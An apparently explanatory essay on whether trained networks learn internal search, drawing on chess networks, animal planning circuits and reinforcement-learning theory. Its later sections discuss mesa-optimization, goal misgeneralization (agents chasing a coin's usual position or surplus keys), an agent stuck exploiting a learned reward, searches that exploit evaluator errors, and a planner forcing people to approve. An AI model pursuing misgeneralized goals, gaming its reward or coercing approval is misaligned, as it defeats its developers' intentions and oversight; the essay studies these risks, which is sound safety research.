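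An essay from 2022 replies that this is the wrong kind of simplicity. The table needs one lookup per decision, while the search may have to check thousands of exits. Measures of program length ignore this difference in computation. Human programmers often ignore it too, because their time is worth more than the computer's, and the essay suggests that this may be why search seems such a natural solution to them. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed, for example 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications in each. If a network uses some of that computation on candidates it then rejects, it has less left for making its first choice better.

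Monroe and colleagues' chess ratings allow a rough comparison between using computation for search and using it for a larger network. Looking one move ahead raised their policy's rating by 92 points but took about 20 times the computation, because code has to run the network on every position the player could move to. For Ruoss and colleagues' models, a network that used 15 times the computation gained 213 points. Doubling the computation again added only 42, so a larger network isn't always the better use of it. The two comparisons start from players of different strengths, and both concern search by outside code.

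The compression argument is strongest against a table of stored answers. A chess network can't store every position, but it generalizes from the ones it has seen, which also saves parameters. The compute argument is strongest where a good evaluation needs most of the network, as it probably does in chess, because a network can't fit hundreds of copies of itself into one run. By contrast, the Sokoban network needs only a few weights to extend a path by one square, so planning fits easily into one run.

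In the discussion of the 2022 essay, one reader expected a network to learn many heuristics and use them to search much more efficiently. The essay's writer agreed that search is a matter of degree, but predicted that gradient descent would favor designs closer to the thermostat. On that view, a trained network might still compare a few candidates but spend most of its computation proposing good ones.

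### A game where heuristics fail

In the 2019 online discussion of the mesa-optimizer paper, one researcher claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another participant replied by describing a game. The player starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the SHA-256 function replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled sequence of 256 bits. The player wins if the first bit of the last hash is 1.

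The function's designers made sure that similar strings have unrelated hashes, so experience with one string is no guide to another. A player that never computes a hash wins half the time. On the last turn, a player that computes both possible hashes wins unless both start with 0, which is 75 percent of the time. Looking ahead over the last k turns gives 2ᵏ possible endings, and the chance of winning is:

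1 − (½)^(2ᵏ)

That is 94 percent for two turns and 99.6 percent for three. (The participant first proposed a two-player version that starts from an empty string. It has only 1,024 possible games, so a network could memorize the winning replies.)

The researcher accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. The game shows that some tasks require search, but gradual training on it would almost certainly fail to produce search. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 rounds, and a network that had learned half of them would predict the first bit no better than chance. The world model would therefore be useless until it was nearly complete, as claimed in the irreducibility argument. Most tasks people train networks on are easier to learn gradually, because similar situations usually call for similar actions. That helps a partly trained world model, but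 it also helps heuristics.

### Whether a distilled policy searches

A policy trained on a search's choices might still perform search internally. The loss compares only the outputs, so a network that recognizes the right move can get the same loss as one that works it out. One reader of the 2022 essay thought AlphaZero's policy network probably performed search more clearly than any other system then in existence. The essay's writer expected that it didn't search, but thought it might fail in unfamiliar situations much as a search would, because it had learned to imitate one.

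Miłosz and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Jenner and others found evidence that Leela's networks look ahead to future best moves. They also describe later work on puzzles with a single winning move, where the middle layers often favored that move and the final layer then replaced it with a safer one.

Looking ahead isn't enough for internal search, because a network could represent the next few moves of one familiar line without comparing it with another. The overruled moves are slightly stronger evidence of search, because the network had at least two candidates and eventually selected one. But a general bias toward safe moves could produce the same switch without any prediction of where either move leads.

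The number of layers also limits how far a network can look ahead step by step in a single run. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network with 15 layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy rose unevenly from 54.7 percent with 2 layers to 81.3 percent with 16, and was no higher with 32. A search carried out layer by layer would benefit from more layers in this way, but so would many other computations.

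Training a network to predict how a game will continue can encourage lookahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network that learned to predict both the best move and the moves that would follow. It rated 653 Elo points above a policy trained only to choose the next move, and 542 above a policy assisted by 100 simulations of tree search. Predicting the continuation therefore improved the network's choices without any search code, although it's unclear from the ratings whether the network compared several continuations or considered only one.

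## How animal and human brains came to plan with older parts

Vertebrate brains are the clearest natural example of a gradual process producing planners. Rats and humans can work out where an action would lead before they take it, and the brain regions they use for this also do jobs that involve no planning. The hippocampus holds maps of places and helps form memories. The striatum learns from reward which actions are worth repeating. It is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that select among competing actions. The jobs of the hippocampus, the striatum and the basal ganglia correspond roughly to the world model, the evaluator and half of the selection step.

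### Settling on one action

An animal can't turn left and right at once, so it has to resolve such conflicts even if it never plans. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes how vertebrates do it. Output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the motor centers that control movements such as walking and shifting the eyes. The cortex sends the striatum what is probably a "proposal" to move. If enough other signals support the proposal, a group of striatal cells inhibits the output cells for that movement, which frees the motor center to act. A second group of striatal cells has the opposite effect.

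Striatal cells also inhibit their neighbors within about 150 micrometers, which in a mouse is roughly the size of the area controlling one limb. Competing movements of the same limb may therefore suppress each other, much as competing directions do in the Sokoban network, without stopping the mouse from chewing while it walks.

The lamprey, a jawless fish, has almost the same circuit as mammals, with matching connections, chemical signals, receptors and ion channels. Its ancestors split from ours about 500 million years ago, though *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey* puts the split at 560 million. So many matching details are unlikely to have evolved twice, which suggests that the common ancestor probably selected actions this way.

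### Values learned from reward

Dopamine cells signal whether an action went better or worse than expected, and this signal changes the connections from the cortex to the striatum. According to *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, the basal ganglia learn to predict their own dopamine signals and cancel the part they predicted. The remaining signal is the brain's counterpart of the error in temporal-difference learning.

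An animal can learn habits in this way without predicting what its actions lead to. The usual test for a habit is to make the reward worthless, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of the food it has been working for. If the rat keeps working at the same rate, it is acting from habit.

Lampreys have the dopamine cells too, and *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* concludes that the system was already well developed in the earliest vertebrates. *Five Breakthroughs* interprets early vertebrates as habit learners with spatial maps. This interpretation fits the anatomy, but similar anatomy can't show exactly what an extinct animal computed.

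The evaluator and the world model aren't fully separate in animals. *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans* reviews evidence that dopamine signals in rats also reflect knowledge of how a task works. In one experiment, stimulating dopamine cells helped rats learn an association between cues without giving the cues any value of their own. The same signal may therefore help train both parts.

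### Maps of places

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which become active when the animal is at a particular location. Together they form a map the animal can use to tell where it is and recognize where it has been. *Spatial Cognition in Teleost Fish* reports that damage to the hippocampus impairs map-like navigation in mammals, birds and reptiles.

The evidence from fish is thinner, because researchers still disagree about which part of a fish's brain corresponds to the hippocampus, or whether any part does. In *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon*, Yang, Mammen and colleagues (2024) recorded activity across the brains of seven zebrafish larvae as they swam freely in a 50-by-25-millimeter chamber. They found about 1,080 place cells per fish. The telencephalon, the front part of the brain, contained 8 percent of the recorded cells but 69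 percent of the place cells. From those cells alone, the team could locate the fish to within about 7 millimeters, compared with 15 for a baseline guess.

Fish also use their maps. *Fish welfare in a changing world* describes fish that take shortcuts and navigate from new starting points, and damage to the region that probably corresponds to the hippocampus impairs these abilities. But *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information* reports goldfish cells that respond to the edges of the environment, so fish may not all represent space as mammals do. Zebrafish and mammals last shared an ancestor about 450 million years ago. That ancestor may have had place cells, or the two lineages may have evolved them separately.

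Biderman, Bakkour and Shohamy suggest in *The Hippocampus Bridges Past Experience with Future Decisions* that the role of the hippocampus may be to record the past to guide future behavior. On this view, guiding choices was not a later addition to the map. But a record can guide behavior without a search, for instance when an animal returns to the last place it found food.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, propose that the map itself contains predictions. In this theory, the hippocampus stores how often the animal can expect to visit each place s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is that number and R(s′) is the reward at s′, the value of s is:

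V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Suppose the cleaning robot's usual route from the hall passes the kitchen after one step and ends at the dock after two. With γ = 0.9, M is 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.81 for the dock. If the reward moves from the dock to the kitchen, the hall's value changes from 0.81 to 0.9 at once, without any simulated steps. If a corridor were blocked, however, the robot's values could be wrong, because M would still describe the old route. Such a map would be a useful intermediate stage, more flexible than a habit and requiring much less computation than a search.

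### Sequences that run ahead of the animal

Rats often pause where a maze branches and look one way and then the other. Johnson and Redish recorded place cells during these pauses and worked out which location the cells represented from moment to moment. Mugan and MacIver (2020) recount in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* that the represented location moved ahead of the rat while the rat stood at the choice point. One would expect this if a map that normally tracks the rat's current location could also simulate where the rat might go next.

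The sequences alone don't show that the rat compares the paths, so other researchers have interfered with the hippocampus. In *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues found that silencing the upper part of the hippocampus changed the rats' hesitations. Kim reports in a doctoral thesis that animals with a silenced hippocampus still recognized their goal in a familiar maze but took longer routes to it.

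In replay, place cells in the hippocampus represent a path while the animal rests. This path sometimes matches a new route that a rat is about to take to a fixed goal. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that silencing much of the hippocampus had minimal effects on that task. Rats can therefore reach at least some goals by new routes without replay, perhaps because a fixed goal lets them rely on a learned sense of direction.

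Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After feedback, when no choice was coming up, people replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which may help preserve those memories. The same mechanism seems to serve both planning and memory.

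### A task that separates planning from habit

Planning and habit are hard to tell apart in navigation because they often lead to the same move. The two-step task avoids this problem. A rat pokes its nose into a left or right choice port. Each choice opens one of two outcome ports 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent of the time. One outcome port gives water on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these water probabilities swap without warning.

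Suppose the rat chose left. The last two columns show which choice the result should encourage on the next trial.

| Result of choosing left | Simple habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual port opens, water | Left | Left |
| Usual port opens, no water | Right | Right |
| Unusual port opens, water | Left | Right |
| Unusual port opens, no water | Right | Left |

In the third row, a planner knows that the port that just gave water is easier to reach from the right. It calculates the value of each choice c from the values of the outcome ports o:

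Q(c) = Σ P(o | c) × V(o)

If the outcome ports have values of 0.7 and 0.3, the choice that leads to the better port 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62, and the other choice is worth 0.38. The rats' choices matched the planning column, and adding simple habits of this kind to a model of their behavior didn't improve its predictions.

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) used this task in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*. They injected muscimol, which silences nerve cells, into either the rats' upper hippocampus or their orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain with many value signals. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, silencing either region reduced the rats' use of planning. So both regions contribute to the behavior, whereas a recording or brain scan could only have shown that they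 were active during it.

A weakness of the task is that each rat trained for a long time with transition probabilities that never changed, so it could have learned the planning column as four rules. Using those rules would be amortized search, and silencing a region that supplied their inputs would look much like disrupting planning.

Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in the Hippocampus*, provide some evidence against this. They recorded 15,361 hippocampal cells or small groups of cells in four rats during the task. Between trials, the activity alternately represented the outcome port just visited as the result of one choice and then the other. On balance, it favored the choice that planning would recommend. These rats seem to have linked the outcome to both possible choices before the next trial, which a rat following four rules wouldn't need to do. However, the recordings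 don't establish that this activity caused the next choice.

People appear to use the same map for planning and navigation. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes a study in which healthy people who planned more in a two-step task also relied more on the boundaries of a space to remember locations. The relationship was much weaker in patients with hippocampal damage.

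### Values for learning and values for choice

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, tested whether the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the values that rats compare when they choose. The two-step task separates the use of value in choosing from its use in learning, because rats choose between choice ports but learn the values of outcome ports.

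The team first recorded 477 cells or small groups of cells in six rats. The value of the outcome port affected the activity of 36 percent of them. Only 7 percent tracked the difference in value between the two choices, and 13 percent tracked the value of the choice the rat had made.

They then used light to silence the area in nine other rats, over 577 sessions. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port reduced planning on the next trial (p = 0.0007; chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop). Silencing it from then until the next choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.64).

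To find out what the silencing had disrupted, Miller and colleagues damaged their model of the rats in three ways. In simplified form, the model learns the value of an outcome port like this:

V(o) ← (1 − α) × V(o) + α × r

Here r is the latest reward and V(o) on the right is the old value, which sums up earlier trials. Weakening the effect of values on choice made all past outcomes matter less. Weakening the reward term made only the latest outcome matter less. Weakening the old value in this update made earlier outcomes matter less without changing the effect of the latest one, as in the rats. The area seems to provide the expected value that learning needs, while some other region makes the comparison.

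This is close to the division between a critic and an actor. It also means that when a brain plans, a strong value signal in it may not be the evaluator used for planning. The result may be specific to this task or to rats. In some experiments where mice and monkeys chose between drinks, disrupting the area did impair the choice they were making at that moment. Reviewers asked Miller et al. to soften their claim for this reason.

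People don't always plan in two-step tasks either. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of planning in such a task among patients or healthy volunteers. But in a harder board game, patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex looked less far ahead than the other participants. That region may therefore help run the search, in addition to whatever it does in simpler choices.

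### Where planning beats habit

An animal that has all the parts may still not benefit from planning. Mugan and MacIver studied which habitats make planning useful by simulating a prey animal that crosses a grid to safety while a predator hunts it. In one condition, the prey planned with a Monte Carlo tree search over up to 5,000 imagined states and planned again after every move. With four possible moves per step, this covers about six steps, while the shortest route to safety took fourteen. In the other condition, the prey picked a complete path that had worked before and followed it to the end.

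In open water, the prey survived more often when it could see farther, and extra planning also helped more. But nearly all the successful paths followed the edge of the space, so habit worked about as well as planning. Habit also worked about as well on land with very little or very dense cover. Planning clearly beat habit only at medium levels of clutter, where patches of open ground alternated with cover, as in a savanna. There the best path depended on what the predator did, and the prey could hide or lure the predator to one side of an obstacle. When the team limited how far the prey could see in these settings, planning lost its advantage.

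Animals can see roughly a hundred times farther in air than in water, so Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land about 380 million years ago favored planning. They also simulated prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering well-connected ones. Its survival rate didn't differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. Rats pause at similar points in a maze, so a brain could get much of the benefit of planning by doing it only occasionally.

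The comparison favors planning because the prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator moved, while its habits were fixed routes that ignored the predator. A reactive policy that responded to the predator's position might have removed much of planning's advantage. The simulations also involve visible predators, whereas Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began in calmer situations, such as using smell to find routes around a predator's den. Animals may later have used the circuits for planning routes to solve non-spatial problems, such as making tools.

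### Learning when to simulate

A brain that can use its map to imagine future moves still has to decide when to do so, since thinking takes time. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a network to make this decision. In each small maze, the network had 20 seconds to reach a goal as many times as possible. A move took 400 milliseconds. The network could instead take 120 milliseconds to imagine up to eight moves. Its own policy chose these moves, and its own world model predicted their results. The network then received the imagined path as an input, along with a prediction of whether the path reached the goal.

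The designers built in the ability to imagine a path and gave the world model its own training signal, but the network had to learn when to imagine and what to do with the result. By the end of training, it imagined a path on about 30 percent of its steps. It became more likely to take a path's first move if the path reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't. Preventing the imagined paths lowered the network's rewards, as did shuffling their timing while keeping their number the same. Miconi and colleagues' agent, by contrast, made a fixed number of imagined attempts.

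Jensen and colleagues gave the same mazes to 94 people. People thought longer, and the network simulated more paths, when the goal was far away and before the first move from a new position. People's thinking time correlated only modestly with the network's tendency to simulate a path, at 0.19, and the correlation fell to 0.07 after the team accounted for distance to the goal. Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance alone, at 0.27. The network therefore reproduces the broad pattern of human thinking times but little of the detail.

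The team also reanalyzed recordings of replay from rats in a maze with movable walls. The replayed paths avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. A rat was more likely to take the first step of a replayed path if that path reached the goal, but only on trials where it knew where the goal was. When a rat replayed several paths in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal. These results fit the idea that replay improves the rat's next choice, but a rat might also replay a route it had already chosen. Experimenters would have to change the replay itself to distinguish between these explanations.

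### How far the comparison with training goes

Evolution specifies the brain's anatomy and learning rules rather than a finished policy, and each animal learns its own maps and values. In the zebrafish Yang and colleagues studied, the map became more precise over 90 minutes of swimming, although some of its structure seems to have existed beforehand. The closest counterpart to evolution in machine learning is therefore the engineer who chooses a network's design and training signals. Gradient descent is closer to the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

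This limits what we can learn from brains about the irreducibility argument. The hippocampus and the striatum can each improve before a planner uses them, because they evolved to learn from different information. In the toy model, such separate uses eliminate most of the delay before a working search appears. A network trained only on reward has to get all its improvements from that one signal, unless engineers pretrain it on text or add a signal for one part, as Jensen and colleagues did for their world model.

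Evolution also tends to keep old systems running beside new ones. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* proposes three stages in the evolution of goal-directed behavior, in which each new set of components works with the earlier ones instead of replacing them. An animal that starts to plan can therefore fall back on habit when planning fails. Gradient descent, by contrast, can change every weight at once, so nothing protects an older skill unless it still helps on the training data.

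The evidence from animals that applies best to trained networks is that each part was useful before planning. The parts helped animals deal with problems such as conflicting movements, delayed rewards and places out of sight, and a trained network can face the same problems.

Brains offer less support for the idea that the parts will soon combine. Fish have basal ganglia, dopamine and some kind of map, yet researchers have found few signs of planning in them. Mugan and MacIver mention triggerfish, and moray eels that hunt with groupers, as possible exceptions. Perhaps planning is seldom useful under water, or perhaps too few people have looked for it. The evidence for planning is also weak in reptiles, which is harder to explain because many live on land and see well. Mugan and MacIver suspect that planning also needs a larger brain and the faster neural computation that comes with warm blood,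 because the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step ahead. A network with useful parts could run into a similar limit if it has too few layers.

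## Whether an existing evaluator becomes the goal of a later search

If an evaluator develops before the search that uses it, it already favors some outcomes when the search begins, and these may not be the ones its developers intended. Suppose that in every building where the cleaning robot trained, a yellow sign hung above the charging dock. The robot's evaluator learned to give high scores to places with yellow signs, which worked well in those buildings. Training then adds a world model and a selection step. In a new building, the yellow sign hangs in the workshop and the dock has no sign. Whether the robot plans a route to the sign or to the dock depends on where its search gets its goal.

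### The search inherits the evaluator

On the simplest account, the robot heads for the sign. In the toy model, an evaluator that already works creates a strong training gradient toward the parts that can use it, so a search is likely to form around whatever scores are available. The search then selects the plan with the highest score. As long as signs and docks coincide in training, nothing pushes the search to target the dock instead of the sign.

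*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned reward model and a learned transition model. If the reward model is biased, improving the transition model can make outcomes worse, because the policy plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

The main objection is that a system can contain several value signals, and the search may not use the one that came first. The Sokoban network chooses routes by the strength of their paths instead of its critic's estimate. In rats, a value signal seems to be used for learning rather than choice. Language-model agents often didn't act on values that a probe could read from their activations. So finding an evaluator inside a network doesn't show that it sets the goal of a search there.

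### The search accepts any goal

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argues that training will favor a search that takes a goal as an input and returns a plan for it, rather than a search with a fixed goal.

Wentworth's best argument is that search is recursive. A planner can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. These problems differ only in their endpoints, so one procedure that accepts any endpoints can solve all of them, and it should take fewer parameters than a separate procedure for each.

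Efficient search needs shortcuts, and if each goal needed its own shortcuts, a general search would lose its advantage. Wentworth replies that shortcuts depend mostly on the environment. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination as a rough guide to which direction to try first. The same guide works for most destinations. Ignoring some constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide is a general method for producing shortcuts.

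Some shortcuts work for only one goal, though, such as Stockfish's rules for finding winning moves. Ivan Vendrov, whose 2022 essay argued that search wastes computation, objected in the comments to the claim about parameters. Vendrov thought that ordinary training favors networks with small weights, which needn't have short descriptions, and that recursion favors search only in networks that can run the same computation repeatedly, which a transformer can't do. Even so, the argument about shortcuts made Vendrov substantially more likely to expect search.

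If Wentworth is right, the old evaluator isn't built into the search, but something still has to supply the overall goal. In the robot, the same evaluator could do this by passing on "reach the yellow sign". Developers who found the planner's goal input could then change the goal without rebuilding the planner. DINO-WM already lets its user set the goal with a picture, but its engineers designed it to work that way.

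### Many values share one planner

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope propose in their "shard theory" that people have no single evaluator. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, summarizes the theory. In this theory, values influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. Rewards form these values by strengthening the thoughts that came before the reward. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the thought of visiting that friend becomes more influential in similar situations.

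Several such values could use the same planner. When the robot's battery is low, one value might set the planner's goal to reaching a yellow sign. When the robot sees a spill, another might set it to cleaning the floor. A search in a new situation would then aim at whatever the active values had come to favor, and a value that mattered in training might not be active.

The best argument for this view is that searching at every moment for the best way to serve one fixed objective would be slow and waste computation, since most situations need only a familiar response. People, the clearest example of general planners, don't plan everything they do around one simple aim.

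The compression argument counts against using many situational rules, because they should take more parameters than one search with one simple objective. Defenders reply that a compact rule could generate suitable goals from the situation, just as a search generates plans. Another difficulty is that values can conflict. If the battery is low and there is a spill, the robot can't recharge and clean at the same time. If it settled the conflict by comparing predicted outcomes, the values together would act as an evaluator of whole plans.

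### The evaluator keeps changing

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes describes human brains, and hypothetical AI that works like them, as planners whose evaluators never stop learning. One learning process improves the world model and finds plans. Another, similar to TD learning, uses rewards to update what the system finds desirable. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only the world model, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire.

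On this account, the search aims at what the evaluator favors, but only until experience changes the evaluator's values. If the robot reaches the workshop and finds no charger, the missing reward lowers the sign's value, and the next search is less likely to choose the workshop. The account fits the evidence that dopamine signals train values throughout an animal's life. It also explains how people can plan for things they have never done, since a desire to visit Paris can guide planning before it has led to any trip.

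The main objection is that the correction works only while updates continue. Developers often freeze a network's weights after training, and the evaluator then keeps its errors. Byrnes emphasizes a different danger, which is that continued updates fit the evaluator to the actual reward, including its flaws. If the reward depends on people's approval, a capable enough planner could learn to force people to approve.

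### How much a deeper search depends on its evaluator

The first and simplest thing to measure is how much harm an inherited error can do. Suppose the evaluator's score for a state is never more than ε away from the optimal value, and the search has an exact world model. It looks h steps ahead, adds up the true discounted rewards on the way, and then adds the evaluator's score for the final state, multiplied by γʰ. It carries out the first action and searches again. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most:

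2γʰε / (1 − γ)

Start with one step of lookahead. At worst, the evaluator overrates the result of a bad action by ε and underrates the result of the best action by ε. The bad action can then win even if its result is 2ε worse, a loss of 2γε after discounting. If the system makes this mistake at every step, its total loss is:

2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε / (1 − γ)

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) includes this one-step bound. We can extend it to h steps with a standard result in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (2022). Looking h steps ahead gives the same choice as looking one step ahead with an evaluator that has had h − 1 backups. A backup replaces a state's score with the best available total of the next reward plus γ times the next state's score. Since the old score is multiplied by γ, each backup shrinks the largest possible error by the same factor. After h − 1 backups the error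 is at most γʰ⁻¹ε, and substituting this into the one-step bound gives the formula.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls as follows:

| Steps of lookahead | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.24 |

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the best possible return is 10, so a loss of 1.8 is serious but limited. The cleaning robot can earn only 1 in total, so a bound of 1.8 guarantees it nothing. These bounds are also worst cases. An evaluator that overrated every state by the same amount would cause no loss.

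The result changes if the search ignores rewards and scores only the final state. Suppose the robot's evaluator gives 0.95 to any place with a yellow sign and 0.5 to everywhere else, including the dock. The sign is one step away and the dock is three, and the robot can wait at the sign.

| Steps of lookahead | Rewards plus final score: sign | Rewards plus final score: dock | Final score only: sign | Final score only: dock |
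|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, the "dock" columns score a place on the way to the dock. A search that counts rewards switches to the dock as soon as it looks far enough ahead to reach it, but a search that uses only the final score goes to the sign at every depth, so it depends entirely on the inherited evaluator.

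Counting rewards helps only if the search has access to accurate rewards. A chess program can use the rules to determine the result of a finished game, but a network searching internally has to predict its rewards. If its reward predictions also favor yellow signs, deeper search won't correct the mistake.

Deeper search also relies more on the world model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a related bound that allows for errors in both the world model and the evaluator. If γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any outcome may be off by 1 percentage point, the model's errors add 1.8 to the bound at every depth, while the evaluator's contribution shrinks as the search deepens.

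### When a search collects value as reward

An inherited evaluator can do more damage if the search adds up its scores from every step. A value estimate already includes the rewards expected later, so summing these estimates counts the same future rewards many times. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this kind of error can cause severe misalignment.

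In their example, an agent waits in a common state and has a small chance at each step of moving to a halfway state, where it receives a reward of −1. From there it can go to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. With an illustrative goal reward of 100 and a 1 percent chance of leaving the common state at each step, an agent that always continues to the goal earns an average reward of 0.97 per step.

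Suppose the agent optimizes a reward that wrongly gives 5 for the halfway state because that state leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while continuing to the goal earns 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing value into reward to any fixed degree has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough.

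An agent will probably get stuck when it can rarely revisit highly rewarding states but can stay in promising ones that give little reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. It had learned its reward function from human judgments that favored progress toward the key, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Using the advantage as the reward avoids this in theory, because the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so waiting earns no reward. But according to Marklund and colleagues, earlier experiments with approximate advantages gave poor results. A search that counts the evaluator's score only once, for the final state, also avoids the problem, but it can still choose the wrong final state.

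### Why a stronger search finds more errors

The plan with the highest score may rank first because the evaluator overrated it, as can happen with actions in Q-learning. The more plans a search compares, the more the evaluator tends to overrate the one that ranks first.

The table shows this in two simple cases. In one, all plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, an evaluator error gives 1 plan in 10,000 a higher score than every ordinary plan.

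| Plans compared | Average error of the winner, normal errors | Chance that a fooling plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% |

If normal errors vary as much as the plans' true values, about half of the winner's lead over an average plan is real, so comparing more plans still helps. Fooling plans are more dangerous because their scores have little to do with their quality. A strong search would probably find one, though a weak search seldom would. A search that improves its plans step by step can find one even faster, as H-JEPA's planner did when it exploited errors in its world model.

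This also limits what the lookahead bound can guarantee. The bound uses the largest error in any state the search might reach, and deeper searches reach less familiar states. If going from one step to ten raised the largest error from 0.1 to 0.3, the bound would rise from 1.8 to 2.1 instead of falling to 0.7.

Defenders of shard theory think this problem assumes the wrong kind of planner. In their view, values also guide which plans a system considers. A person who cares about a friend doesn't search through every imaginable plan for the one that produces the strongest feeling of friendship. A system that understands its own judgment could likewise avoid plans that would mislead it. But it would have to recognize such plans in advance, and a network that had just begun to search probably couldn't.

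### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents pursue when a familiar sign of reward no longer coincides with the reward. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained their agents with PPO, the actor-critic method used for the Crafter agent.

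In the game CoinRun, the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was later somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Agents trained in mazes gave similar results. One that was trained with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

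In a game with keys and chests, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had come to pursue keys, a means to the reward, even when it had no use for more of them.

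The team also compared the CoinRun agent's actor with its critic. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned the wrong goal, but not quite the same one as the actor. When the team made the final wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached it.

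This matters for inheritance because the actor's behavior would be a poor guide to what a search using the critic would do. If engineers gave this agent a world model and had it choose moves by the critic's values, it might stop at the wall. Its developers would then have to distinguish three goals: reaching the coin, which they intended; moving right, which the actor does; and reaching the wall, which the critic favors.

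The experiments don't test such a search. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and goal misgeneralization can happen without it. The closest evidence on search comes from Miconi and colleagues' agent, which released the angels much less often when the experimenters lowered the reward it received in its imagination. Scores can therefore steer an agent that has learned to use imagined outcomes, but in that experiment they came from outside the agent.

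If the coin is out of place in 1 level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses almost nothing on average, so training on average return does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that minimizes the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. A neglected type of level then matters however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training on average return but not approximate training on worst-case regret. In grid worlds, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

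### What training can still change

Once a search has formed, further training can correct its evaluator only if the training situations reveal the error, as a building with the sign and the dock in different places would. Langosco and colleagues included displaced coins from the start of training, so their results don't show how easily later training would correct an agent that had already learned the wrong goal.

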